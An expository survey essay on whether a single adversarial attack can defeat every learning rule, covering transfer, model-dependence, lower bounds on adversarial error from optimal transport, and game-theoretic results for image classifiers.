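# Can an adversarial attack succeed against every learning rule?

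## What it means for an attack to depend on the learner

An adversarial attack is an input, or a change to training data, designed to make a machine-learning model err. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces the idea to work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. The field grew quickly after 2013, when two groups independently found that an attacker with full access to a neural network can use gradient optimisation to compute inputs that make it err.

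Researchers also found that an input computed against one network often caused errors in other networks that the attacker had no access to. The limiting case of this transfer is an attack that succeeds whatever procedure produced the model. Whether such an attack can exist depends a good deal on what counts as success and which procedures are included.

### The terms, with a stop sign

A *classifier* is a function that assigns a label to each input. A *learning rule*, or learner, is a procedure that takes training data and returns a classifier. A *model* is a classifier produced by training. *SoK* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024), a survey of what attackers know about their targets, defines a "training function" much like a learning rule, as the algorithm the defender uses to generate the model. Two learning rules may produce different models from the same road photographs.

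An *evasion attack* changes only the input to a trained model. For example, an attacker might alter a photograph of a stop sign that the model labels correctly, or put stickers on the sign itself, until the model returns "speed limit". In a *poisoning attack*, the attacker instead adds doctored sign photographs to the training data so that the finished model makes errors.

Most of the theory gives the evasion attacker a *perturbation budget*, the largest change allowed under some stated distance. Fenaux and Kerschbaum work through the example of projected gradient descent, a standard attack that moves an image step by step in the direction that raises the model's loss, pulling it back inside the budget after each step. On one common set of small colour photographs, its budget lets each colour value change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Such budgets only crudely measure how much change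 people see. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel looks subtle to a person but, for most images, is a large change under any of the usual distances.

Projected gradient descent is a *white-box* attack because it needs access to the model's internals. A *black-box* attacker can at most submit inputs and see the model's outputs. However, the attacker can train a substitute model (the *surrogate*), use full access to it to craft an adversarial input, and submit that input to the real *target*. If the target also gets it wrong, the attack has *transferred*.

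Transfer, in which the same altered input fools different models, is easy to confuse with a *universal perturbation*, which is a single change that causes one given model to err on many inputs. For example, the same faint pattern might cause a model to misread stop signs, yield signs and parking signs. A change can have both properties, and Vassilev and colleagues report that universal perturbations carry over between network architectures. But a pattern that causes one network to misclassify ten thousand photographs is still universal even if it has no effect on another network.

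### Dependent and independent attacks

*Characterizing the Weight Space for Different Learning Models* (Musunuru, Paranjape and colleagues, 2020) defines an attack as *model-dependent* if it succeeds against one type of learning rule but not others, and *model-independent* if it succeeds against any learning rule. In a small experiment in the paper, images built to fool an ordinary network mostly failed against an associative memory, which stores patterns and recalls the one closest to its input.

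They then argue that an attack built against an ensemble, meaning several models at once, should become model-independent "in a rough sense" as one adds more kinds of model, because earlier work had shown that such attacks generally succeed against other models too. But they also claim, without proof, that "strictly speaking, adversarial attacks are always model dependent".

In the strict sense, an attack depends on the learner if even one learning rule resists it, because independence requires success against every rule. This is very easy to satisfy. For example, a rule could ignore its training data and return a classifier that labels everything "stop sign". No alteration of a stop sign photograph will make that classifier err. The classifier is useless on a road, and anyone who cares about the question will want to admit only reasonably accurate learners, but the definitions do not include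 that condition.

The names also make it easy to confuse learning *rules*, which the definitions are about, with *models*, which experiments test. Two networks trained by the same procedure from different random starting weights are two models but one rule, so an attack that transfers between them has not been tested on a second rule. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of networks with different architectures. Fenaux and Kerschbaum list the assumptions about the target behind each attack in their survey, and three of the transfer attacks they compare on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, relied on the target's own training data and training function. Success under those conditions is informative about architectures, but it doesn't show whether the attack would work on a model trained in a completely different way.

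### One attack for all, or a different one for each

Three statements get mixed up in this area. Write $W(a, L)$ for "attack $a$ beats learner $L$", with the training data held fixed.

- Every learner has some attack that beats it: $\forall L\, \exists a\; W(a, L)$.
- One attack beats every learner: $\exists a\, \forall L\; W(a, L)$.
- Every attack has some learner that resists it: $\forall a\, \exists L\; \neg W(a, L)$.

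Either a single attack beats every learner, or every attack has some learner that resists it, but not both. The claim that every learner has some attack that beats it is weaker than the claim that a single attack beats them all, and it can be true even when no such single attack exists.

Suppose one learning rule returns a classifier that recognises stop signs by their red colour, and another returns one that recognises them by their eight-sided outline. The attacker can either tint the photograph blue or put tape over the corners of the sign. A person still reads STOP in both cases.

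| | Blue tint | Taped corners |
|---|---|---|
| **Colour learner** | errs | correct |
| **Outline learner** | correct | errs |

Each row of the table contains an error, so each learner has an attack that beats it. But neither column contains two errors, so no single attack beats both learners. Even if every model we tried was breakable, then, it does not follow that a single attack breaks every model.

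An attacker can beat both learners by tinting the photograph and taping the corners, which is a small example of the ensemble recipe. But the perturbation budget may be too small for both changes, and a third learner whose classifier relies on the letters would still label the sign correctly. If the budget allows, the attacker can smudge the letters too, but somebody can then train a classifier on the sign's position at the junction. "Model-independent in a rough sense" seems a fair description of such an attack, because it works against the learners in the ensemble and any others that happen to share their weaknesses.

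The central question in Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2026), *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, is when the existence of an attack against each individual model implies a single attack that transfers to all models in a class. They also warn that even if no attack beats every defender, there may be no defender that withstands every attack, because a different one may survive each attack. In the table, for example, neither attack beats both learners, yet each learner loses to one of the attacks.

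*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) treats the contest as a zero-sum game and defines a pure Nash equilibrium as a classifier and an attack that are each the best response to the other. The table has no such pair. If the defender uses the colour learner, the attacker tints, so the defender switches to outlines, the attacker switches to tape, and the defender returns to colour. But an attacker who chooses between the two tricks by coin toss beats each learner half the time, and mixed attacks like this are a main tool in proofs about learners with limited resources.

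### Patching a known attack

Even among accurate learners, there is a short argument that no fixed input beats them all. Let $x^*$ be the altered photograph and let $y^*$ be its true label, "stop sign". Take any accurate learning rule $L$, and let $f$ be the classifier it returns. Now define a new learning rule that runs $L$ and then returns

$$f^*(x) = \begin{cases} y^* & \text{if } x = x^* \\ f(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

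The patched classifier $f^*$ differs from $f$ on at most one input, where $f^*$ is correct, so it is at least as accurate as $f$ and resists the attack. The same construction works for any finite list of labelled inputs, with a longer table, so every such list has an accurate learning rule that resists it. If "attack" means a fixed input, Musunuru and colleagues are correct that attacks are always model-dependent.

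Few people would call a lookup table learning, though it satisfies a definition that allows "any learning rule". A more serious problem is that whoever writes the table must already know the attack. If one colour value in $x^*$ changes by a single step, the entry no longer matches, and the patched classifier falls back on $f$, which very likely errs as before. An attacker with access to $f^*$ can also run projected gradient descent again to find a new image.

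Gilmer and colleagues gave a version of the argument that does not rely on rote learning. Any attack procedure that ignores the defender's model defines a distribution over inputs. The defender can sample from that distribution and train a new model that does better against the procedure, though this does not make it immune. This defense stops working once the attack depends on the parameters of the defender's model, because there is then no fixed distribution to sample. Gilmer and colleagues think confusion on this point wasted a good deal of effort. Researchers proposed statistical detectors for adversarial inputs without stating whether the attacker or the defender moves first, and Carlini and Wagner then broke many of them with attacks designed around the detectors.

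*Adversarial training* is a practical extension of the patch. The defender generates attacks against the model while it is still training, adds them to the data with their correct labels, and repeats. Because each round uses new attacks, the model can gain some resistance to inputs nobody has listed. According to Vassilev and colleagues, adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered data and requires much more computation.

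### How to make the question hard again

If a lookup table were the last word, there would be little more to discuss. Three changes to the rules take away its power.

The simplest way to rule out a learner that just memorizes answers is to count errors over a whole distribution of attacked inputs, because a finite table doesn't help when almost every attacked photograph is new. The natural measure is then the *adversarial Bayes error*, the lowest error rate that any classifier can reach when the attacker may use the full perturbation budget. When it is above zero, every learning rule has at least that error rate. The clearest case is an attack that turns members of two classes into the same input, so no single answer can be right for both.

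Another option is to restrict the learners to a named family of classifiers, or to those with limited data or computing power. Gluch and colleagues limit computing power. They define a transferable attack as one that succeeds against every defender up to a given size, using inputs that the defender cannot tell from natural ones. They add the second condition because success alone would typically be too easy, since the attacker could send inputs from far outside the ordinary data that no small defender could answer correctly.

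The remaining change is to the order of play, which affects what counts as one attack. If the attacker goes first, an attack is an input or a distribution of inputs, and the defender may patch against it. If the defender goes first, an attack can be a procedure, such as projected gradient descent, that takes the model and produces an input to suit it. If every learner has some attack that beats it, then a procedure that looks up the right attack for each model beats every learner. Finding a separate attack for each learner is then enough to give a single attack that beats them all, although running that procedure in a reasonable time may not be feasible. A claim that an attack works on every learner is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the attacker saw the model first.

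Whether the attacker or the defender moves first can matter less when the defender randomises. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) proves, under stated conditions, that the lowest risk a randomised classifier can guarantee against any attack equals the highest risk an attacker can force without seeing the classifier.

### What counts as success

So far an attack has "succeeded" when the classifier errs. Errs compared with what? Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three answers in the literature. Let $x$ be the original input, $x'$ the altered one, $h$ the classifier, and $c$ the function that gives true labels. An attack might count as a success when

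- $h(x') \neq h(x)$: the classifier's prediction has changed;
- $h(x') \neq c(x)$: the prediction departs from the true label of the *original* input;
- $h(x') \neq c(x')$: the prediction is wrong about the *altered* input.

All three definitions agree if the classifier labeled the original input correctly and the alteration is too small to change the true label. A faintly speckled stop sign is still a stop sign, so for many image experiments the choice of definition makes no difference. In general, though, the definitions can give very different results.

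Diochnos and colleagues use *monotone conjunctions* to show how much the two standards can differ. In these concepts, which are among the simplest, the label is "yes" exactly when certain bits of the input are all 1. Suppose the true concept requires five particular bits, but the learner has chosen a conjunction of a hundred. In a random input, about fifty of those hundred bits will be 0, so the attacker needs about fifty flips on average to change the classifier's answer from "no" to "yes". The classifier therefore looks very robust by the prediction-change standard. But the attacker can cause an error with far fewer flips by switching on whichever of the five true bits are off. The correct answer then becomes "yes" while the classifier still returns "no". By the paper's theorem, causing an error takes at most six flips on average. FIND-S, a classic learning algorithm, produces overlong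 conjunctions like this for a large set of targets.

The choice also determines which statements about learners and attacks are true. Suppose a perfect classifier, one that agrees with the truth everywhere, faces an attacker whose budget is large enough to paint over the stop sign and turn it into a real speed limit sign. The classifier correctly returns "speed limit". Its prediction has changed and no longer matches the original label, so the attack has succeeded by either of those standards. The same attack would succeed against every learner that recognises speed limit signs, so it beats every competent learner, yet it is worthless as a discovery. If success is instead judged against the true label of the altered input, no attack beats the perfect classifier, so it is false that every learner has some attack that beats it.

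For this reason Diochnos and colleagues measure error against the altered input's own label by default. Experimenters often have no independent way to find that label, so they use the original label and a small budget instead, which is reasonable as long as the budget really is small.

Experiments also report success as a rate, which should be compared with a baseline. Fenaux and Kerschbaum note that the usual figure, the share of attacked inputs that the model gets wrong, overstates the success of attacks on weak models. In one comparison, a transferred attack reached 45.4% against the image classifier Inception-v3. They list a 23.8% error rate for that classifier on unaltered images, so leaving every photograph unchanged would have scored more than half as much.

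## Proofs that cover every classifier: attacks that merge two classes

Suppose an attacker can alter a photograph of a stop sign and a photograph of a speed limit sign until the two images are identical. A classifier that gives one answer per input will give both the same label, so it will be wrong about at least one of them. This is true for any learning rule and any amount of training data. Choosing the label at random doesn't help, because the chances of labeling each sign correctly still add up to at most one.

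In this argument, an answer is an error if it differs from the label of the *original* photograph. Someone could object that the merged picture no longer shows either sign, but that objection is easier to assess after the mathematics.

### What a fixed attack can achieve

Take two equally common classes, 0 and 1, and an attack that the attacker has settled on in advance. After the attack, inputs from class 0 follow some distribution $q_0$ and inputs from class 1 follow $q_1$. Let $A$ be the region of inputs where a classifier answers "1". It errs on members of class 0 that land inside $A$ and on members of class 1 that land outside it, so its error rate is

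$$\tfrac12 q_0(A) + \tfrac12\bigl(1 - q_1(A)\bigr) = \tfrac12\bigl(1 - [q_1(A) - q_0(A)]\bigr).$$

The best classifier makes the square bracket as large as possible. The largest value it can take, over all regions $A$, is the *total variation distance* between the attacked classes. This is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. The lowest error that any classifier can reach against this attack is therefore

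$$\tfrac12\bigl(1 - \mathrm{TV}(q_0, q_1)\bigr).$$

A learner that knew both distributions could reach this error by answering, for each input, with whichever class produces it more often.

A fixed attack therefore beats every classifier only to the extent that it makes the classes overlap. Suppose an attacker puts a yellow sticker on every stop sign but not on speed limit signs, and the sticker fools every existing model. The attacked classes still don't overlap, so the total variation distance between them is 1 and the lowest possible error is zero. As in the patching argument, a learner that knows about the attack can treat the sticker as another feature of stop signs.

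A simple example shows the difference between merging two classes and merely moving them. Suppose each input is a single number. The numbers in one class follow a bell curve with mean +1, and those in the other follow a bell curve with mean −1, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. Without an attack, the best classifier assigns positive numbers to the first class and negative numbers to the second. It is wrong only when a number falls more than two standard deviations from its class mean in the direction of the other class, which happens 2.3% of the time. Now suppose an attacker shifts every number towards the other class by a fixed amount.

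| Shift | Error of the original classifier | Lowest error of any classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 84.1% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 97.7% | 2.3% |

A shift of 1 puts both classes on top of each other at zero, so no classifier can do better than guessing. A shift of 2 makes the classes swap places. On the original classifier, the swap causes almost twice as many errors as the merger and by far the most of any attack in the table. But a learner that accounts for the swap can reverse its answers and return to 2.3% error. An attack that causes a high error rate on existing models can therefore be easy to undo.

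### Pairing up the classes

The table does not show whether an attacker who may move each number by at most 0.5 could do better than a plain shift, perhaps by varying the change from input to input or by looking at the classifier first. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) answered this for any two equally common classes in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, by turning it into a problem about pairs of inputs.

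Two inputs from different classes *conflict* if the attacker can turn both into the same input. If the budget is $\varepsilon$, they conflict whenever they lie within $2\varepsilon$ of each other, because the attacker can move each one to the midpoint. For example, a budget of 8 steps per colour value is enough to merge two photographs whose colour values differ by up to 16 steps.

Now pair each member of class 0 with a member of class 1, using every member exactly once. There are many ways to do this, and some leave more pairs out of reach of each other than others. Let $D_\varepsilon$ be the share of pairs that do *not* conflict, under the pairing that makes this share as small as possible. For continuous distributions one pairs up probability instead of individual members, and the problem becomes one of *optimal transport*, which asks for the cheapest way to carry one heap of earth into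 the shape of another. Here carriage is free up to a distance of $2\varepsilon$ and costs 1 per unit of earth beyond that. The theorem gives the adversarial Bayes error as

$$R^*_\varepsilon = \tfrac12\bigl(1 - D_\varepsilon\bigr).$$

Half of the proof takes only a few lines. For a given classifier, let $r(x) = 1$ if it is right about $x$ and about everything the attacker can turn $x$ into, and let $r(x) = 0$ otherwise. If $x$ and $z$ come from different classes and conflict, the classifier cannot be safe on both, so $r(x) + r(z) \le 1$. If they don't conflict, the sum can be 2. Let $k(x,z)$ be 0 for a conflicting pair and 1 for any other pair, so that in every case

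$$r(x) + r(z) \le 1 + k(x, z).$$

Averaging both sides over the pairing turns the left side into the classifier's accuracy on class 0 plus its accuracy on class 1, which is twice its overall accuracy under attack. The right side becomes 1 plus the share of pairs that don't conflict. The accuracy is therefore at most $\tfrac12(1 + D_\varepsilon)$ and the error at least $\tfrac12(1 - D_\varepsilon)$. The argument doesn't depend on how the classifier works.

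The other half of the proof uses a duality theorem from optimal transport to show that some classifier reaches this error. With finitely many images, this step reduces to the König–Egerváry theorem, a classical result about matchings. Suppose there are three stop signs and three speed limit signs. The first stop sign is so faded that it conflicts with all three speed limit signs, the second conflicts with only one, and the third conflicts with none. That makes four conflicting pairs, but at most two of them can be chosen without using the same image twice. Two errors are also enough for a classifier, because no conflicts remain among the other four images if it accepts errors on the first two stop signs. The König–Egerváry theorem says that the largest number of non-overlapping conflicting pairs always equals the smallest number of images that must be given up to remove every conflict. The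 lowest possible error is therefore two images out of six, and the faded stop sign accounts for only one of them despite its three conflicts.

The pairing also yields an attack. The attacker finds the best pairing, moves the two members of each conflicting pair to a common meeting point, and leaves the rest alone. The attacker needs to know the data but not the learner, and no classifier has an error below $R^*_\varepsilon$ against this attack. Inspecting the classifier first cannot help an attacker push the best classifier's error any higher, though it may help a great deal against a worse one. So if "beats" means "forces an error rate of at least $R^*_\varepsilon$", a single attack beats every learner whenever $R^*_\varepsilon$ is above zero. The patch fails here because, even if the learner knows everything about the attack in advance, no table entry for a meeting point is correct for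 both members of the pair.

Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, give a simpler proof for attacks with a distance budget, and they work out the pairing for several families of distributions. For two bell curves with equal spread $\sigma$ and means $\mu_0 < \mu_1$, the adversarial Bayes error is

$$R^*_\varepsilon = Q\!\left(\frac{(\mu_1 - \mu_0)/2 - \varepsilon}{\sigma}\right),$$

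where $Q(t)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$, as long as $\varepsilon$ is less than half the distance between the means. With the numbers from the table and a budget of 0.5, this gives $Q(1)$, or 15.9%. The plain shift is therefore already the best possible attack at that budget. Beyond half the distance between the means, the answer is 50%, and a constant classifier does as well as any other.

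*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) presents the adversarial Bayes error as the payoff of an attacker who tries to "blunt" all classifiers at once. Dohmatob's bound pairs inputs that lie within $\varepsilon$ of each other instead of $2\varepsilon$. The bound is valid but lower than the true value, giving 6.7% instead of 15.9% in the example. Pairing within $\varepsilon$ is correct when the attacker can alter inputs from only one class, as with spam, where spammers disguise their messages but nobody disguises ordinary mail. Dohmatob also points out that a shift such as the one in the table would be a "doubly" universal perturbation, because it works against all classifiers and on many inputs.

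### Small changes that merge classes

An attack can merge two classes without changing any one part of the input by much. Suppose each input consists of a hundred independent measurements instead of one number. Each measurement has a mean of +0.2 in one class and −0.2 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. A single measurement is nearly useless, but a classifier that adds up all hundred errs only 2.3% of the time. An attacker who can change each measurement by 0.2, a fifth of its standard deviation, can move every mean to zero, which raises the lowest possible error to 50%. If the same information came from one measurement with means of +2 and −2, a change of the same size would raise the error only from 2.3% to 3.6%.

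Bhagoji and colleagues derive the general rule behind this. When the budget limits the change to each measurement separately, the attacker can erase any measurement whose class means are no further from zero than the budget, and can only weaken the others. The best classifier should then ignore the erased measurements, even though they are useful on unaltered data. The best classifier can therefore change with the budget, and resisting the attack may require giving up some accuracy on unaltered inputs.

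All these figures assume a learner that knows the two distributions exactly. Bhagoji and colleagues also calculated the lowest average error of any learning rule that sees only a limited number of examples, in a version of the problem where the class means are themselves random. After seeing the data, the learner can do no better than treat its best estimate of the means as the truth. In a low-noise case that others had studied earlier, the number of examples needed for robust learning grows roughly in proportion to the number of measurements and to the square of the budget. A learner with too few examples therefore cannot reach the adversarial Bayes error, whatever its rule. (An attacker who corrupts the training data can worsen this shortage of information, which is a matter for poisoning attacks.)

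The pairing bound also differs from proofs that rely on concentration of measure, which start from the mistakes a classifier makes on ordinary inputs. The pairing bound can be well above zero even when some classifier makes no such mistakes.

### Three or more classes

With more than two classes, three or more inputs from different classes may merge at a single point. If ten equally common classes all merge this way, the best classifier is wrong 90% of the time. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023) handle the general case in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*. They list every group of images from different classes that the attacker can turn into the same input, then use a linear program to find the lowest possible error.

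One of their small examples shows that the order of play matters again once there are three classes. Suppose a stop sign, a yield sign and a parking sign are equally common, and the attacker can merge any two of them into the same picture but not all three. A deterministic classifier, which always gives the same answer to the same input, can be safe on at most one of the signs, so an attacker who sees it first can force an error of two thirds. A randomised classifier can lower the error to one half by choosing with equal probability between the two signs that could have produced a merged picture. The attacker can guarantee an error of at least one half against any classifier, without seeing it, by turning each sign into one of its two merged pictures with equal probability. The error rises to two thirds against a deterministic classifier only because the attacker can predict its answers.

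If an attacker can turn all three signs into the same input, tossing a coin no longer helps, and a single fixed attack makes every classifier wrong two thirds of the time.

### Do real images merge?

The theorem applies to any data, so it doesn't show whether real images lie close enough together for the attack to work. Bhagoji and colleagues computed the bound on three standard collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). They chose two classes from each collection, such as the digits 3 and 7 from MNIST, and took 2,000 training images per class. They then measured the distance from every image in one class to every image in the other, marked the pairs within twice the budget, and computed the largest matching.

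When the budget limits the largest change to any single pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, the lowest possible error for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST is almost always zero until the budget reaches 0.5. It then jumps to 50%, because the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. For CIFAR-10 the lowest possible error rises above zero only after a budget of 0.2, so the classes are still fully distinct at more than six times the customary budget of 8 steps out of 255, or about 0.03. Pydi and Jog also found a lowest possible error of zero for another pair of CIFAR-10 classes, at budgets as high as 40 out of 255.

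*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measures the gap between classes in MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and a subset of ImageNet. Apart from a handful of very noisy examples, images with different labels are three to seven times the typical attack budget apart. An attack can merge two images only if they are within twice the budget of each other, so almost none of these can be merged. The gap also held between test and training images, which is some evidence that it is not just an accident of one set of pictures.

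Some images merge without any attack because the dataset contains the same picture twice under different labels. These are also rare. *OCCAM* (2024) reports only four duplicates with conflicting labels among 40,000 training images from Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

The results are similar for all ten classes at once when the budget limits the straight-line distance, which combines the changes over the whole image. Dai and colleagues compared their bounds on the full training sets with the best models with mathematically proven resistance. For scale, changing every colour value in a CIFAR-10 photograph by 8 out of 255 is a straight-line distance of about 1.7.

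| Images | Straight-line budget | Lowest possible error | Best certified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MNIST** | 1.52 | 0% | 27% |
| **MNIST** | 2.0 | 0% | 44% |
| **CIFAR-10** | 1.0 | 0% | 60% |
| **CIFAR-10** | 2.0 | 0% | 80% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the bound concerns a fixed set of training images that a classifier could memorise. But a large gap remains when the network's error is also measured on training images. On three CIFAR-10 classes (planes, birds and ships), adversarial training could not bring a network's error much below 60% at a budget where the best possible error is near zero. Larger networks helped only slightly. Conflicts among three or more images had little effect on the bound. At a straight-line budget of 3, CIFAR-10 has about 3 million conflicting triples and 10 million conflicting groups of four, and adding them to the calculation left the bound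 unchanged.

Bhagoji and colleagues had already seen this gap with two classes. Their adversarial training stopped converging beyond a straight-line budget of 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. They suspected that too many attacked images lay close to the boundary between the classes. Yet by their own bounds, reducing every classifier to guessing takes a much larger budget on CIFAR-10 than on the other two datasets. Adversarial training failed at the smallest budget on the classes that are hardest to merge, so merging cannot be the main reason it failed.

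*Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (2021) extends the bound to cross-entropy, a common training loss that also accounts for how confident a model is, and again finds that networks fall short of the optimum. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) continues this work, covering several classes and a wide range of losses.

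A learning rule can misclassify images even when the classes are widely separated. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) describes images that are far from every other class but even farther from the rest of their own. A rule that copies the label of the nearest training image will get such an image wrong. The measured gaps between classes therefore show that a resistant classifier exists for these images, but not that a known learning rule finds it.

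### What a sample can show

A bound of zero on 4,000 images is exact for those images but probably too low for the whole population of possible images. A classifier fitted to the sample does at least as well on it as the classifier that is best for the population, so on average the sample gives too low a figure for the adversarial Bayes error.

The difference can be large. In the example with a hundred weak measurements, a budget of 0.2 merges the two classes completely, so no classifier can do better than guessing. If we draw 2,000 members of each class, two members from different classes conflict only if they differ by at most 0.4 in *every one* of the hundred measurements. The chance of this is about $10^{-67}$ for a given pair, so a search of all 4 million pairs will find no conflicts. The calculation will then give a lowest possible error of zero, although the true value is 50%.

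The same doubt applies to the zeros measured on photographs, because a photograph has thousands of values. Dohmatob notes that the number of samples needed to estimate the pairing grows exponentially with dimension. He calls this the absence of a free lunch for the attacker, who also has to find the merging attack from samples. Real images are not clouds of independent noise, so the true figure for photographs may well be close to zero at small budgets, but distances between a few thousand images cannot establish this.

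Pydi and Jog tried to overcome the limits of the sample by surrounding each image with a cloud of random noise and computing the bound for the clouds. With their widest noise, the lowest possible error on two CIFAR-10 classes at a straight-line budget of 3 rose from 0 to 25%. Much of that increase comes from the noise. Its spread in each colour value was half the average distance between images of the two classes, which makes a typical pair of clouds overlap enough to cause 15.9% error even without an attacker. Because a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values, a typical noisy copy is nearly 28 times as far from its original as the originals are from each other. The 25% bound is correct for these very noisy images but has little bearing on ordinary photographs.

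### Ambiguous or adversarial?

If an attack can turn a stop sign and a speed limit sign into the same picture, it seems strange to say that a classifier has misread that picture. Nobody would call a uniform grey square an adversarial example of the digit 3. Pydi and Jog acknowledge that the result depends on judging errors against the original label, because a perfect classifier judged by the altered input's own label makes no errors even when an attack merges two classes.

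The objection is right about a large class of cases. If a person who sees only the attacked picture can still tell which sign it was, that person is a classifier that the attack has failed to beat, and the classes have not merged. An attack that defeats every classifier must therefore leave people guessing too. The field's best-known attacks make a network fail on pictures in which a person sees nothing wrong, so they cannot defeat every classifier.

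But an ambiguous input can still do harm. Many labels record where the input came from, which the input itself may not reveal. A fraudulent email that copies a bank's real message word for word is still fraudulent, and a filter that lets it through has made a harmful mistake, even though no filter could distinguish the two messages from their text alone. Similarly, in the bell curve example, a measurement of 0.3 has no single true label, since both classes sometimes produce it. The attack makes such values more common, and the errors this adds are as real as the original 2.3%.

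In these cases a better learning rule doesn't help, because the input no longer contains the information that distinguishes the classes. The defender has to get that information from another source. A mail filter can check the sending server, and a car can check its map for the speed limit on that road. The attacker then has to merge the classes on the new measurement too, and a budget that was large enough for the text or the photograph alone may be too small for both.

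## Proofs about one attack against all learners of limited means

An attack that merges two classes removes the information that separates them, so no learner can recover it. An attacker could also leave the information in the input but make it too hard to extract with limited data, memory and computing time. Every real learner has these limits, so an attack that beats all learners within them would be nearly as damaging as one that beats every possible learner.

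Most learners have their own weaknesses. We can use game theory to study whether these separate weaknesses imply that a single attack works against all of those learners.

### From many attacks to one

In a *zero-sum game*, whatever one player wins, the other loses. Here the attacker picks an attack, the defender picks a learner, and the attacker wins if the learner errs. With the colour and outline learners, an attacker who chooses between the two tricks by coin toss wins half the time. No attacker can do better, because a defender who chooses between the two learners by coin toss defeats either trick half the time.

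John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite zero-sum game has a balance point like this. Let $q$ be a random choice among the attacks and $p$ a random choice among the learners. Then

$$\max_q \min_L \Pr_{a \sim q}[a \text{ beats } L] \;=\; \min_p \max_a \Pr_{L \sim p}[a \text{ beats } L].$$

The left side is the success rate an attacker can guarantee against every learner by drawing an attack from one probability distribution, without seeing the learner. The right side is the success rate of the best attack against the distribution over learners that is hardest to attack. So if for every distribution over learners some attack succeeds with probability at least $v$, then a single distribution over attacks succeeds against every learner with probability at least $v$.

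Knowing only that each *individual* learner has some attack guarantees much less. Suppose a hundred learners each rely on a different feature of the stop sign, and the perturbation budget lets the attacker spoil only one feature. Each learner has an attack that beats it every time. But a defender who picks a learner at random survives any given attack 99 times out of 100, so the best single attack has a guaranteed success rate of only 1%. The theorem always provides one attack for all the learners, but its guaranteed success rate depends on how much their weaknesses overlap.

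### Attacking a known list of classifiers

Perdomo and Singer (2019), in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, computed single attacks against short lists of classifiers that the attacker can inspect. They define the best attack on an image as the random mix of small changes that does the most damage to whichever classifier resists it best. Attacking the average of the classifiers can be far from optimal, because it may leave one of them unaffected.

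Their method builds the mix in rounds, starting with equal weight on every classifier. In each round, the attacker looks for the change that fools the largest total weight of classifiers, then reduces the weight of those it fooled, so the others count for more in the next round. At the end, the attack picks one of the collected changes at random. For $n$ classifiers, the number of rounds needed to come within $\delta$ of the best possible success rate is proportional to $\ln n / \delta^2$, so it grows slowly with $n$.

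The search inside each round is much harder. With $k$ labels and $n$ classifiers there are $k^n$ combinations of answers, and the attacker may have to check whether it can produce each one. Five classifiers with three labels give 243 combinations, which is manageable, but twenty classifiers with ten labels give $10^{20}$. Perdomo and Singer prove that the search is NP-hard in general, even for linear classifiers with two labels, which means no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. A single good attack on many learners may therefore exist but be too hard to find.

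For neural networks, they replaced the exact search with projected gradient descent. They tested it on five ImageNet networks, using 100 photographs that all five had classified correctly. The last column below shows the accuracy of whichever network did best on each photograph, averaged over the photographs.

| Attack | Average accuracy of the five | Accuracy of the best network per photograph |
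|---|---|---|
| **Built on one network** | 70.2% | 99% |
| **Built on the five averaged together** | 26.2% | 55% |
| **Best single change found** | 16.2% | 36% |
| **Random mix of changes** | 15.1% | 24.2% |

Mixing hardly changed the average, but it made the attack much less likely to fail against even one network. The attack built on one network failed against at least one of the others on almost every photograph.

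Gradient descent may also have missed better attacks. In a similar test on five linear classifiers of handwritten digits, the exact search brought the last column down to 16.8%, while the gradient version brought it down only to 52%, about the same as the attack on the average. The guarantee also covers only the classifiers on the list, so a sixth network could resist the whole mix.

### Attacking a whole family

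A longer list would still not cover every learner, so *Adversarial Example Games* (Bose, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) extended the game to infinite families of classifiers. The attacker knows only which family the target belongs to, such as networks of a certain architecture, and has some data similar to the target's training data. It never sees or queries the target.

Two networks train against each other. The *generator* $g$ takes an image $x$, its label $y$ and some random numbers $z$, and returns an altered image within the budget. The *representative classifier* $f$ comes from the target's family and learns to label the altered images correctly. With $\ell$ as the classifier's loss, they play

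$$\max_{g}\, \min_{f \in \mathcal F}\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell\bigl(f(g(x,y,z)),\, y\bigr)\bigr].$$

If $f$ is the best classifier in the family $\mathcal F$ against this generator, every other member has at least as high a loss. The attacker can then use the generator against a target that nobody has examined.

The guarantee weakens as the family grows, because a larger family may contain a better classifier. Bose and colleagues illustrate this with points arranged in two interlocking crescents, one for each class. The best attack slides each crescent as a whole towards the other if the classifiers are limited to straight boundaries, but pushes the tips of the crescents together if the boundaries can curve. If the family contains every possible classifier, the generator's best strategy is to make the altered image contain as little information as possible about the original label, which again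 means merging the classes.

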